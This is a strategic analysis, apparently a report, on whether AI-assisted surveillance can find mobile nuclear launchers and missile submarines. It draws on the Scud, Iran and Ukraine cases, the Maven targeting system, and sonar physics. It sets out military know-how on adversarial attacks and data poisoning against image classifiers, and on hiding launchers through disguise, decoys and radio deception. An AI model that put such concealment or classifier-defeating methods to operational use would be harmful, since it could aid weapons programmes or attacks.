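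To follow a launcher through a gap in coverage, software has to narrow down where it could have gone. The software rules out roads that later images show are empty and gives more weight to places launchers have used before, such as shelters and launch sites.

American planners did much of this by hand before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Loss describes how fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands jointly identified "Scud baskets", areas from which Iraq might launch its mobile Scud missiles. They mapped the roads launchers could use and the places launchers could hide, and marked out areas to attack. No Scuds appeared in that war, so the method was never tested.

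A prediction also changes when a sensor finds nothing. Suppose software gives a 40 per cent chance that a launcher drove to a particular valley. If a sensor searches the valley and finds nothing, and it would detect a launcher there nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. If the launcher could be in an underground shelter, and the sensor would detect it only two times in ten, the chance falls only to about 35 per cent. Good hiding places therefore make launchers harder to detect and also make a failed search less useful for correcting the prediction.

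The software can learn habits only from past behaviour, mostly peacetime exercises. No country has ever carried out a full dispersal, so nobody has data on how crews would behave in one. More frequent images would reduce the need to predict. Poulson reports in *The next year of AI target analysis* that at an event in early 2025, a product manager from the AI company Anthropic imagined combining commercial satellite images to follow a tank "from factory to field" instead of seeing it three times a year. This was a hope for the technology, and a dispersed launcher is a harder target than a tank whose crew is not hiding.

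### Confident mistakes

Target-recognition software can make confident errors when conditions change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) describes an experimental American program, based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first used data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but assigned its answers 90 per cent confidence, which he blamed on the training data.

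Simpson did not give the number of images or explain what the 25 per cent measured, and the program was experimental, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate later systems are. The gap between the program's accuracy and its confidence matters more for data fusion. A fusion system that treated 90 per cent confidence as a 90 per cent chance of being right would put the odds at 9 to 1. If the true chance were 25 per cent, the odds would be 1 to 3, so the system would overstate them by a factor of 27.

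Developers can correct a model's confidence scores by comparing them with known results, but the correction holds only under similar conditions. A country at war may use roads, camouflage or launchers that the developers have never seen.

### Loss, Johnson and Kallenborn

Two years before the Air Force disclosed its test, Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, argued that image recognition would not make a disarming strike possible, mainly because of a shortage of training data. AlexNet, a well-known early network, was trained on 1.28 million images. Photographs of commercial trucks are abundant, but those of missile launchers are scarce and may not include every model.

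Because launchers are far rarer than ordinary trucks, a classifier can become more likely to miss them. In a country with 200 launchers and a million trucks, a program that labels every vehicle an ordinary truck is right 99.98 per cent of the time but finds no launchers. Developers can penalise missed launchers more heavily or add artificial images of launchers to the training data, but then the program flags more trucks that resemble launchers.

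Loss and Johnson also argued that an attacker needs to know what a vehicle does, but a picture shows only what it looks like. Sharper images do not fully solve this, because they give the program irrelevant details to learn from as well as useful ones. Finally, an attacker cannot test its system against a real dispersed force without starting the war it is preparing for, so even a program that did perfectly in simulations might fail in a real attack.

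The defence analyst Zachary Kallenborn replied three weeks later in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019). He accepted most of these technical limits but objected that no military would use a classifier alone. Spies and radio intercepts can narrow the search, drones can collect more training images, and analysts can verify what the software finds. He added that the attacker needs to know every launcher's location only once, for long enough to strike, rather than at all times.

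Human checks work well against false alarms but less well against missed launchers, because an analyst reviewing alerts doesn't see vehicles the system didn't flag. Other intelligence might reveal some of them. Kallenborn acknowledged that verification takes time and thought AI was unlikely to threaten mobile forces from day to day.

The two sides also had different attackers in mind. Loss and Johnson mainly considered a government that would want near-certainty before it struck, and for which one surviving warhead might be too many. But they conceded that leaders who trusted their missile defences might accept an imperfect capability. The brief opportunity Kallenborn describes matters most to such leaders, especially if they already believe war is coming.

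### Current military use

The 2019 argument is partly out of date, because the shortage of launcher photographs is now less of an obstacle. Many newer vision models first learn general visual patterns from huge collections of unlabelled images, and developers can then adapt them to a new kind of object with far fewer labelled examples. But developers still lack images of any launcher that its owner has never shown, and launchers are still rare among trucks.

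Figures for the speed and volume of current systems are easier to find than their error rates. Maven has grown from a tool for analysing video into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, intelligence reports and information about American forces, and suggests ways to strike a target. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites the reporter Katrina Manson, who says the system has more than 179 data feeds. She says it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

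Maven has also spread quickly. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October 2026, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

The war with Iran showed the pace such systems can support. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that after three weeks American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the scale and pace of the American and Israeli operations as the new element, and attributes the pace to widespread use of AI. But the number of strikes does not show how many targets the software identified correctly, or how many were moving vehicles. Newsmax reported that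 the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on the system's performance.

A successful detection can still lead to a strike on the wrong people, as may have happened during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is correct, nobody had correctly identified the men in the vehicle.

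Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a companion analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, reached the same conclusion about early military AI in Somalia. This lack of evidence does not prove that the software made targeting worse, since civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes commanders order and what risks they accept.

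Human checks may also weaken as the list of targets grows. Manson describes an army targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the system had flagged each target. In the base-rate example, an analyst who accepted every alert would approve 1,000 false alarms. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes an Air Force official, Cropsey, who favours narrow uses in which operators have a good sense of what the answer should look like and can question it. Operators searching a whole country for rare vehicles have much less basis for judging the system's answers.

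Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator. An operator watching live video can still call off an attack, but someone approving a distant missile strike from a satellite image may not get a second look at the target.

### Fooling the classifier

The state that owns the launchers can also attack the classifier directly with adversarial inputs, which are images, objects or signals altered so that the classifier mislabels them. These inputs work because a neural network calculates its score from a very large number of pixel values. Thousands of changes, each too small to notice, can alter the score a great deal if they all push it in the same direction. The program may then classify a launcher as a bus with high confidence, even though a person would still see a launcher.

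The hunted state can look for ways to fool the enemy's program without having a copy of it, by studying a substitute it has built itself. Fetter and Sankaran cite experiments in which inputs designed to fool one network also fooled networks that other developers had trained separately, and even programs of a different type. But inputs that fool one program don't always fool another, so the hunted state can't be sure that what works on its substitute will work on the enemy's program.

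Changing a digital file is much easier than changing how a real vehicle looks from space. Researchers have altered stop signs to fool the software of self-driving cars. They have also hidden cars from overhead image detectors by placing printed patches on the roof or on the ground around the car. A missile launcher would be harder to hide this way. In a satellite image with half-metre pixels, a launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers only about 240 pixels, so fine patterns would blur away. The pattern would also have to work from different angles, in changing light and when partly covered in mud. Imaging radar does not record the colour of paint, so a pattern that fools a camera may have no effect on it.

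Data poisoning attacks the classifier earlier, during training. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes it as manipulating the training data so that the program learns the wrong thing. Kallenborn suggests that changing the labels on an enemy's training images could corrupt every system that uses the resulting program. Changing labels requires access to the data, which a military would try to protect. But the state that owns the launchers has some influence over the data without breaking in, because it decides which vehicles foreign satellites can photograph in peacetime.

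False signals can overload the search even if the launchers remain visible. They might include fake radio traffic or computer-generated images that an enemy finds in public sources. If false signals and ordinary trucks disguised as launchers raised the false-alarm rate in the example from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the classifier would produce 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts would be correct. A second sensor would help only if the deception did not affect it too, so the state hiding the launchers has a reason to fake several kinds of evidence at once.

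### Why neither side has a general solution

The most obvious defence is to include adversarial inputs in the training data. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this reduced the risk somewhat but that no one knew how to eliminate it. Networks tend to learn little beyond the specific alterations they were trained on. In one experiment that Fetter and Sankaran cite, networks trained on distorted images outperformed people on those distortions but did very poorly on others. Training on images speckled with black and white dots did not prepare them for a different kind of random noise.

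Other defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. In 2020 researchers defeated all 13 of the recently proposed defences they tested by designing attacks for each one. But a defence can usually stop a particular attack that its designers know about. As of 2024, Fetter and Sankaran knew of no universal attack or universal defence.

A state tracking mobile launchers has to recognise them under every alteration the other side might try, and it cannot list all of these in advance. The state hiding the launchers needs only one alteration that works, but it has to choose without access to the enemy's program, and a disguise that fools the software may look odd to an analyst. The tracking state can also change its program overnight, whereas repainting or rebuilding hundreds of launchers takes much longer.

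Recognition software can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke apart as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot missile-defence system, whose designers had expected intact missiles. Engineers had to make eleven changes to the software before the system worked. A nuclear attacker would have no time for such repairs between its first strike and the enemy's retaliation.

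Fetter and Sankaran conclude that technologically advanced and determined states can offset any vulnerability that machine learning creates, and they urge particular caution about using it against Russia and China. Smaller states may lack the expertise to design the necessary deceptions, but Fetter and Sankaran think North Korea or Iran could get help from Russia or China.

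## Hiding launchers, and what actual hunts have shown

Most ways of protecting a launcher are physical and much older than machine learning. Tunnels and camouflage prevent detection, decoys and disguise prevent identification, and irregular movement, radio silence, jamming and attacks on satellites prevent tracking. The hunter can counter each of these, so the outcome depends largely on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. Few prices are published, but it is often clear which side has the cheaper task.

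### Tunnels and camouflage

A tunnel hides a launcher from cameras and radar and protects it from most conventional bombs, but its exits are vulnerable. If 30 launchers share a complex with three exits, an attacker has to watch only three places while they are underground, instead of following 30 vehicles on the roads. The attacker can also bomb the exits shut. The owner then has to dig the launchers out with bulldozers, which the attacker can also bomb.

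The United States and Israel did both in Iran in 2026, according to *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, an April CNN report by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues. Iran had spent decades preparing its tunnels. Reopening a blocked tunnel takes only earthmoving equipment, while closing it again takes an aircraft and another bomb. Once the tunnel exists, each round of closing and reopening therefore costs the owner less than the attacker.

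Camouflage is even cheaper. Iranian crews hid launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026). A country has thousands of such places, and the attacker can't search them all. But a launcher has to come out to fire, and a drone already overhead can then attack it within minutes.

An attacker can also try to put a tracking device on the vehicle itself. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes devices so small and cheap that New York's police put them in fake pill bottles to follow thieves. Such a device would keep working in a barn or a crowd of other trucks, though probably not deep underground. Attaching it requires an agent inside the missile force or a way of planting it from a distance. Long and Green did not know whether American intelligence could do either.

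### Decoys and disguise

A disguise makes the real target look like something common. A decoy is a false target made to look real, which gives the attacker more to shoot at. If a state with 200 launchers built nine decoys for each, an attacker who could not tell the decoys from the launchers would face 2,000 targets. Firing one warhead at each would take more than half of the American stockpile.

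But a decoy has to match the real launcher in every way the enemy can measure. A wooden copy may pass in a photograph, but it doesn't reflect radar like metal or give off the heat of a warm engine. A launcher also rarely travels alone. The CIA's *SOVIET SS-20 IRBM EQUIPMENT UPDATE*, a declassified report on a Soviet medium-range missile, counted 110 to 170 vehicles at a regiment's base, including radio vans and a satellite communications vehicle. Each new kind of sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive. If analysts recognised 90 per cent of the decoys in the example, only 380 targets would remain.

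Disguise works better because the civilian economy supplies the look-alikes for free. If the same 200 launchers look like ordinary freight trucks in a country that has 300,000 of them, there are 1,500 trucks for every launcher. Even if the attacker could rule out 90 per cent of the trucks, it would still have 150 suspects for each launcher. The owner also doesn't have to simulate the look-alikes' behaviour, because they are real trucks in normal use.

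The Soviet Union tried to build a weapon of this kind. In July 1983 it ordered work on a small intercontinental missile called Courier, in response to a similar American project, Midgetman. *Project of a mobile ground-based missile system "Courier"*, a translated article on the military-history website Military Review, gives the missile's length as 11.2 metres and its weight as 15 tons, later 17. The SS-25, the road-mobile missile that entered service in 1985, weighed more than 100 tons with its launcher.

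The Courier missile was small enough to fit inside a standard cargo container or semi-trailer. Its designers chose an ordinary tractor and trailer, the MAZ-6422 and MAZ-9389. Engineers tested the pair near Moscow in September 1984, then drove it for a long time on public highways, including the route from Leningrad through Kiev to Odessa, to measure the stresses its cargo would undergo. Fetter and Sankaran write that the missile weighed about as much as a normal load, and that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have distinguished the truck from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads.

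The disguised version apparently never got beyond preliminary research. According to Military Review, no communication and control equipment with the necessary performance would fit on a civilian truck. A nuclear crew must be able to receive orders, and aerials or a convoy of guards would have given the truck away. The Soviet government cancelled Courier in October 1991, after four tests that ejected a simplified missile from its container but before any real flight. The Federation of American Scientists page *RSS-40 Kuryer* attributes the cancellation to political concessions to Washington, while Military Review also cites the failing economy. Courier showed that a missile could be made small enough to disguise, but it never established whether a disguised force could operate.

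Iran has since shown something similar with a shorter-range weapon. *Iran's Missile City* (Pape, 2026) describes a video, released by Iran's Revolutionary Guards in November 2026, of a civilian-style truck raising a missile into launch position. The video shows that the vehicle exists, but not how many there are or whether one could survive a search.

The best way to defeat a disguise is to find where the missile was loaded. If a satellite or an agent watches a truck leave a missile base, looking like other trucks helps only if it can get lost among them. The owner therefore has to load the missile under cover and mix the truck with real traffic. Radio signals can also expose a disguised launcher. The Soviet Union put its SS-24 missiles on disguised trains, which The War Zone's *The Soviet Union’s Railway-Based Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Had An Inflatable Nosecone* describes as almost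 impossible to find on 99,000 miles of track. But a Russian officer quoted by Long and Green wrote, relying on Western press reports, that American satellites had located the trains by intercepting their coded radio messages.

### Irregular movement, silence and attacks on satellites

A launcher that the enemy has already identified can still escape by moving unpredictably over a large area. According to a Soviet document from about 1990, translated in *A note on mobile missiles* (Podvig, 2021), a full division of 36 road-mobile missiles had 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometres to patrol. If one nuclear warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres, as in the earlier example, an attacker that had lost track of the division would need at least 1,400 to 1,800 warheads to cover its patrol area.

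Moving launchers is expensive and risky for their owner. According to the same document, the Soviet Union considered halving its patrols because it feared accidents and sabotage. An attacker can also narrow the search area by mapping, over years, which roads can bear a launcher's weight and which sites crews prefer, so crews that return to the same clearings lose much of the benefit of a large patrol area.

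Radio silence prevents the enemy from locating a crew by its transmissions, but the crew still needs orders. Iraq's crews used telephone lines and couriers in 1991. Long and Green point out that a nuclear force run this way would react slowly, could go only where a line or courier could reach it, and might never hear from its leaders if an attack cut the lines. A crew can instead hide its transmissions among false ones. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could fairly simply and cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, with generative AI producing the false messages. The hunter would then have to spend time pointing a camera or radar at every transmitter.

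Jamming drowns out a radar's echoes but also reveals the jammer's location. If a state jams only around its launchers, it shows the enemy where to look, so it has to jam empty areas as well.

A state could stop the tracking by destroying the satellites, and Russian and Chinese analysts have written about doing this to American forces. The hunter could respond by deploying too many satellites to destroy. SpaceX launches 60 of its Starlink communication satellites on one rocket and plans to launch 400 on a larger one, so it could replace losses in batches. If a small radar satellite costs $5–10 million, a state that fires a more expensive missile at each one spends more than the hunter loses. An attack on satellites would also warn the hunter that its opponent expected war, while the hunter was deciding whether to strike.

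### American efforts against Soviet missiles

In July 1985, the year the SS-25 entered service, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. Long and Green pieced together its history from declassified documents and other published accounts. An official history of the US National Security Agency gives the programme's goal as being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force.

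The programme relied heavily on intercepting radio. A Soviet launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and guards, who might radio each other or headquarters. Satellites could locate a transmission to within several kilometres. Reading the messages was harder but more useful. If a crew reported reaching "location XYZ" and analysts had already learned which clearing that was, they knew the launcher's exact position.

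The second part of the programme was a stealthy high-altitude drone that would enter Soviet airspace and watch the launchers continuously. The drone was very expensive, and the United States cancelled it after the Cold War, before it entered service.

The attacker also had to aim its missiles in time. A 1988 analysis found that new procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. If the missiles then flew for 30 minutes, a launcher driving at 50 km/h could go 35 kilometres before the warheads arrived. Covering a circle of that radius would take at least 136 of the hypothetical warheads, or about 12 if the launcher had to stay on one straight road. Long and Green stress that the SS-25's weight limited it to certain roads, which would have brought the number closer to 12.

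The American goal was easier to reach than it sounds because, according to Podvig, only about 20 per cent of the Soviet mobile regiments were on patrol or at field positions on a normal day. An attack that destroyed all the bases but nothing in the field would have eliminated 80 per cent of the force if the crews had not fired first. But the crews could fire from their garages at a moment's notice, and in a crisis every launcher was supposed to leave its base. Soviet planners assumed that mobile missiles could still hit up to 80 targets in the United States after an attack. Podvig thinks that figure represents the missiles normally on patrol.

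The evidence that the hunt succeeded is much weaker than the evidence that the United States tried hard. Censors removed two pages about the hunt from the National Security Agency's history, and the story about the trains is third-hand. American forces never had to attack a Soviet launcher. Long and Green take no position on whether a first strike would have worked, but they argue that other analysts were too confident that it could not.

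According to the Soviet document, planners saw no serious threat from the few American imaging satellites of the late 1980s but expected mobile missiles to become a risky choice around 2000. They planned longer patrols and electronic countermeasures at first, and later silos able to withstand 5,000 atmospheres of pressure, compared with 100 for existing ones. Russia kept its mobile missiles despite the forecast. The concerns Podvig describes are about imaging satellites, so the planners may have paid too little attention to radio.

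### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers during the 1991 Gulf War. American and allied aircraft controlled the sky within days and flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers. The Iraqi launcher crews hid, drove out to fire and left within minutes. They communicated by landline and courier, which left little radio traffic to intercept. The attackers also had not identified the crews' prepared launch sites or hiding places before the war.

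Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces on the ground claimed around 20 more. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official study, later found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the objects they hit were probably decoys or other vehicles, such as tanker trucks, that looked like launchers on the sensors. Historians still dispute the ground teams' claims (Roman 2026, *Hunt the archer, not the arrow*).

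Long and Green give five reasons why this failure is a poor guide to a nuclear attack, although many analysts cite it as evidence that mobile missiles are safe. The United States had not studied Iraq's launchers for years beforehand, as it had Soviet ones. Iraq's communications would not suit a nuclear force. The attackers used aircraft with conventional bombs rather than fast nuclear missiles. The Scud weighed less than half as much as an SS-25, so it was easier to move and hide. American commanders also took few risks to stop the Scud because it was inaccurate, carried a conventional warhead and could not reach the United States.

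The first two reasons are persuasive for Russia, which has a large mobile force that American intelligence has watched for decades. The argument about size is weaker for newer nuclear states, because many of their launchers carry short- and medium-range missiles and may be as easy to hide as a Scud. The argument about warheads is also limited. A nuclear weapon can destroy a launcher even when its location is uncertain by a few kilometres, but in 1991 the attackers often had no idea where a launcher was, or mistook another vehicle for one.

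### Israel and Iran in June 2025

The next large test came in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran for twelve days and made both fixed launch sites and mobile launchers a main target. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel had destroyed more than half of Iran's launchers.

Iran's rate of fire did fall, by 82 per cent over the first five days according to *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, published by JINSA, an American institute that supports close military ties with Israel. It also reports that Iran replaced its large salvoes with smaller strikes as it lost launchers. But the rate of fire is a poor measure of how many launchers were lost, because crews also stop firing when they are hiding, when they are out of contact or when their commanders decide to save missiles.

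Iran kept or recovered enough of its missile force after June 2025 to fight again eight months later. When the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, Iran fired more than 500 missiles before its rate of fire began to fall, according to Verkkouutiset's *Maanalaiset ohjuskaupungit muuttuivat heikkoudeksi*, a Finnish summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

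The attackers began by bombing the entrances to Iran's underground "missile cities". With most of Iran's air defences gone, slow surveillance aircraft then circled above the exits, and jets or armed drones struck whatever moved. Satellite images showed wrecked launchers scattered around the entrances. American commanders reported that Iranian launches had fallen by 86 per cent in four days. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told the Journal that Iran's missile force was no longer mobile or hard to find.

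In This is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?*, security experts said that AI-assisted analysis, along with better satellites and airborne sensors, had made mobile launchers much more vulnerable than in 1991. In Hvylya's *Israel claims 300 missile launchers destroyed*, the analyst Hoffmann credits older methods for the early success, citing pre-war intelligence on bases and dispersal routes and the large number of drones he presumed were flying over Iran almost unopposed. Neither account separates the software's contribution from what good intelligence and control of the air would have achieved without it.

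The claim of 300 destroyed launchers dates from early March. *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that Israel's chief of staff said on 11 March that Iran had lost about two-thirds of its launchers. Progress had already slowed by then. On 13 March, *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the number of launchers had hardly changed during a week of intensive bombing.

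By early April, Israel believed that only 20 to 25 per cent of the launchers were still operational, while American intelligence thought that roughly half had survived. Britzky and colleagues explain that Israel did not count launchers trapped underground as survivors, and that the American figure might include them. Digitpatrox, a website that reposted an account of the same estimates, gives Israel's count as about 200 launchers destroyed and another 80 blocked in tunnels. We can use these numbers to check whether the blocked launchers account for the difference between the two estimates.

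| | If 20% were operational | If 25% were operational |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 200 | 200 |
| Blocked underground | 80 | 80 |
| Operational | 70 | 93 |
| Total before the war | 350 | 373 |
| Share surviving, with blocked launchers included | 43% | 46% |

The blocked launchers account for most of the gap between the Israeli and American figures. Counting them as survivors raises the Israeli figure to 43–46 per cent, close to the American "roughly half". The two governments mainly disagreed about whether to count a buried launcher as lost.

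Many buried launchers survived. Ynet (2026) reported on 4 April that Iranian forces were digging launchers out and using them again, and that American officials could not tell how many had been inside the bunkers they had struck. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. In May, the CIA estimated that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its pre-war mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles, according to press reports cited in *Square Peg in a Round Hole* by the pseudonymous military historian Secretary of Defense Rock (2026). President Trump had said that perhaps 18 or 19 per cent of Iran's missile capability remained.

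The rise from about half to 75 per cent is consistent with Iran having recovered buried launchers, though the agencies may also have counted differently. Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran’s Missiles Aren’t Gone* (2026) cites an American finding that Iran had rebuilt 30 of 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

Some disputed the higher figures. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from a hawkish Washington institute, estimates that Iran lost about half of its launchers and a third to a half of its missiles. It points out that nobody had published a reliable pre-war total and that the reported 70 per cent covered both ballistic and cruise missiles. The American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, told the Senate that the reports were "not accurate" but gave no number of his own.

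There is still no firm count of Iran's missiles or launchers. In November 2026 American officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said that confidence in such estimates can be extremely low even with all the classified information. Published estimates of the share of launchers lost range from 25 to 80 per cent, and all come from intelligence agencies, officials or institutes with a view on the war rather than from anyone who has inspected the launchers.

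The campaign had also cost the United States $29 billion by mid-May, though much of that went toward striking Iran's navy, factories and leadership. Each surviving launcher added to the cost by forcing the defenders to use interceptors. Roman puts the price of a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million and writes that Washington halted a new round of strikes in July, after 13 nights, because interceptors were running short. He therefore argues for hunting launchers harder, because destroying one prevents all its future launches.

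### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's strategic force without having to track moving targets. Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in wooden cabins on ordinary trucks, whose drivers took them close to Russian air bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out and hit aircraft at four bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

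Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Within days, American officials estimated that it had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten of those. Video from the drones and satellite images of the parked aircraft made this claim easier to check than any claim about launchers in Iran, yet Ukraine's figure was about twice the American one.

Russia had already tried to protect its bombers by painting full-size outlines of aircraft on the ground at some bases and laying tyres on the wings of real ones. An American military official later said the tyres could confuse image-matching software. Both methods cost almost nothing. But a painted outline casts no shadow and returns no aircraft-shaped radar echo. It may mislead somebody studying a single satellite photograph, but it is unlikely to fool a drone operator with a camera a few metres above it. The tyres can't hide an aircraft from that operator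 either.

Russia's air defences were largely intact, but they were designed to stop aircraft and missiles crossing the border, not drones launched next to the runway. A similar attack might work against mobile launchers at their bases, although these are usually kept in garages. It would be much less useful once the launchers had dispersed. The actual attack was far too small to disarm Russia, which still had its submarines, its land-based missiles and most of its bombers.

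The Ukrainian trucks are better evidence that disguise works than that counterforce does. They were disguised launchers that crossed a huge country with effective police and security services without being recognised, as Courier was supposed to do. The comparison is imperfect because Russia was not searching its freight traffic for launchers, as an enemy hunting Courier would have been, and because the Ukrainian trucks had to stay hidden only until a single attack.

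### When the hunter has one attempt

A nuclear first strike must destroy nearly every launcher before any can fire, a standard none of these hunts had to meet. In Iran, the attackers chose the moment, knew where the bases were and had spent years gathering intelligence, yet Iran still fired more than 500 missiles. A first strike that let a nuclear power fire even 1 per cent of that number would have failed.

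In a conventional war, trapping a launcher in a tunnel is almost as good as destroying it, because it can't fire while the battle lasts. But a nuclear second strike can come days later, so a trapped launcher remains part of the owner's deterrent if the owner still has bulldozers and a crew willing to dig it out. An attacker would have to keep watching every exit after the first strike, or use nuclear weapons to collapse the tunnels.

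Control of the air is equally hard to reproduce. Slow aircraft could circle over Iran's tunnels because little was left to shoot them down. Over Russia or China, they would have to survive some of the world's densest air defences before the war had begun. Long and Green suggested that a stealthy drone such as the American RQ-170 could slip through gaps in those defences, for example by flying from Afghanistan across northern Pakistan into western China. The United States has since left Afghanistan, and an RQ-170 crashed in Iran in 2011, so even Iran's weaker defences carried some risk. North Korea is closer to Iran in this respect than to Russia or China.

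In the first days in Iran, the attackers seem to have destroyed what their pre-war intelligence had found, and then had much more difficulty with the launchers that remained. They had time for this slower hunt because the war went on for weeks. Fetter and Sankaran argue that a military can learn its opponent's tricks during a long conventional war or a series of wars, but is unlikely to have that chance before a nuclear one. States may avoid practising all their countermeasures in peacetime, so the attacker would meet some of them for the first time during the strike.

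The state hiding its launchers has the same problem. A disguise, a false radio network or a plan for moving between satellite passes may fail when exhausted crews use it for the first time. Iranian crews improved their methods over two wars, but lost many launchers in the process. A nuclear state can practise dispersal in peacetime, but this lets the enemy use satellites and radio receivers to learn where its launchers go.

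## The contest over missile submarines

Missile submarine crews rehearse dispersal far more thoroughly than the crews of truck-mounted missiles do. On every patrol, they have to leave port, dive and stay hidden for weeks, sometimes while foreign navies are searching for them. Both the submarine crews and the navies searching for them have learned from decades of this practice, but most of the results are kept secret.

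Most of the sensors that can find missile trucks cannot detect a submerged submarine. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, assumes that satellites can detect any boat in port or on the surface. But seawater absorbs radar and most radio waves within a short distance, and even the light that penetrates it best fades within a few hundred metres. Sound can travel hundreds of kilometres, so submarine hunters mostly listen for their targets.

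### What sonar can hear

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to listen without transmitting. A nuclear submarine always makes some noise, because machinery has to turn the reactor's heat into motion and the propeller disturbs the water. Shipbuilders reduce this noise by mounting the machinery so that less vibration reaches the hull and by designing quieter propellers. Because passive sonar doesn't give away its user, it is well suited to attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines. It measures the direction of a sound but gives at best a rough estimate of the distance.

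Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. The pulse weakens on its way to the submarine, and the echo weakens further on its way back. A submarine can therefore hear an active sonar from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, and its captain can steer away.

In the ocean, sound first slows down with depth as the water gets colder, then speeds up again further down as the pressure rises. Sound bends towards the layer where it travels slowest, called the deep sound channel, and can stay within it for hundreds of kilometres with little loss. Shallow seas have no such channel, so hydrophones there detect sound over much shorter distances.

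A submarine's speed also affects how far away it can be detected. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study that modelled American sensors in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage that Chinese submarines can use to reach the open Pacific. The study estimated that a large array of seabed hydrophones could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90 kilometres. Covering the strait would take two arrays with a range of 63 kilometres, or 25 with a range of 5 kilometres.

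Local conditions explain much of that spread. In the deep part of the South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan Island, a small change in direction can alter the loss of sound by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Stefanick writes that such variations can shorten detection ranges more than decades of work on quieter submarines have. Warming may also favour the submarine in the long term. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that it is reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

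### Finding a submarine and following it

A searcher can sweep an area in parallel strips, like someone mowing a lawn, and be sure of passing any object that stays still, but a submarine may move into a strip already covered. If it moves at random, the chance of having detected it after time *t* is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time needed for one complete sweep. The chance is 63 per cent after one sweep and 95 per cent after three.

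If a missile submarine patrols 500,000 square kilometres, an attack submarine that can hear it at 5 kilometres and searches at 20 km/h needs 2,500 hours, or 104 days, to sweep the area once. It needs about ten months for a 95 per cent chance of detection. Ten attack submarines could reach that chance in one month if they never stopped to investigate a false alarm. But sonar software tests its data thousands or millions of times an hour, so operators can keep false alarms manageable only by letting it miss faint submarines.

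After an attack submarine finds a missile submarine, it has to work out how far away the target is. A faint sound may come from a quiet submarine nearby or a louder one in the distance. The attack submarine can tell which by changing course and measuring how the direction of the sound shifts, but to do this repeatedly without falling behind, it has to be faster than its target while remaining unheard. According to Stefanick, trailing by passive sonar becomes unreliable without an advantage in both speed and quietness.

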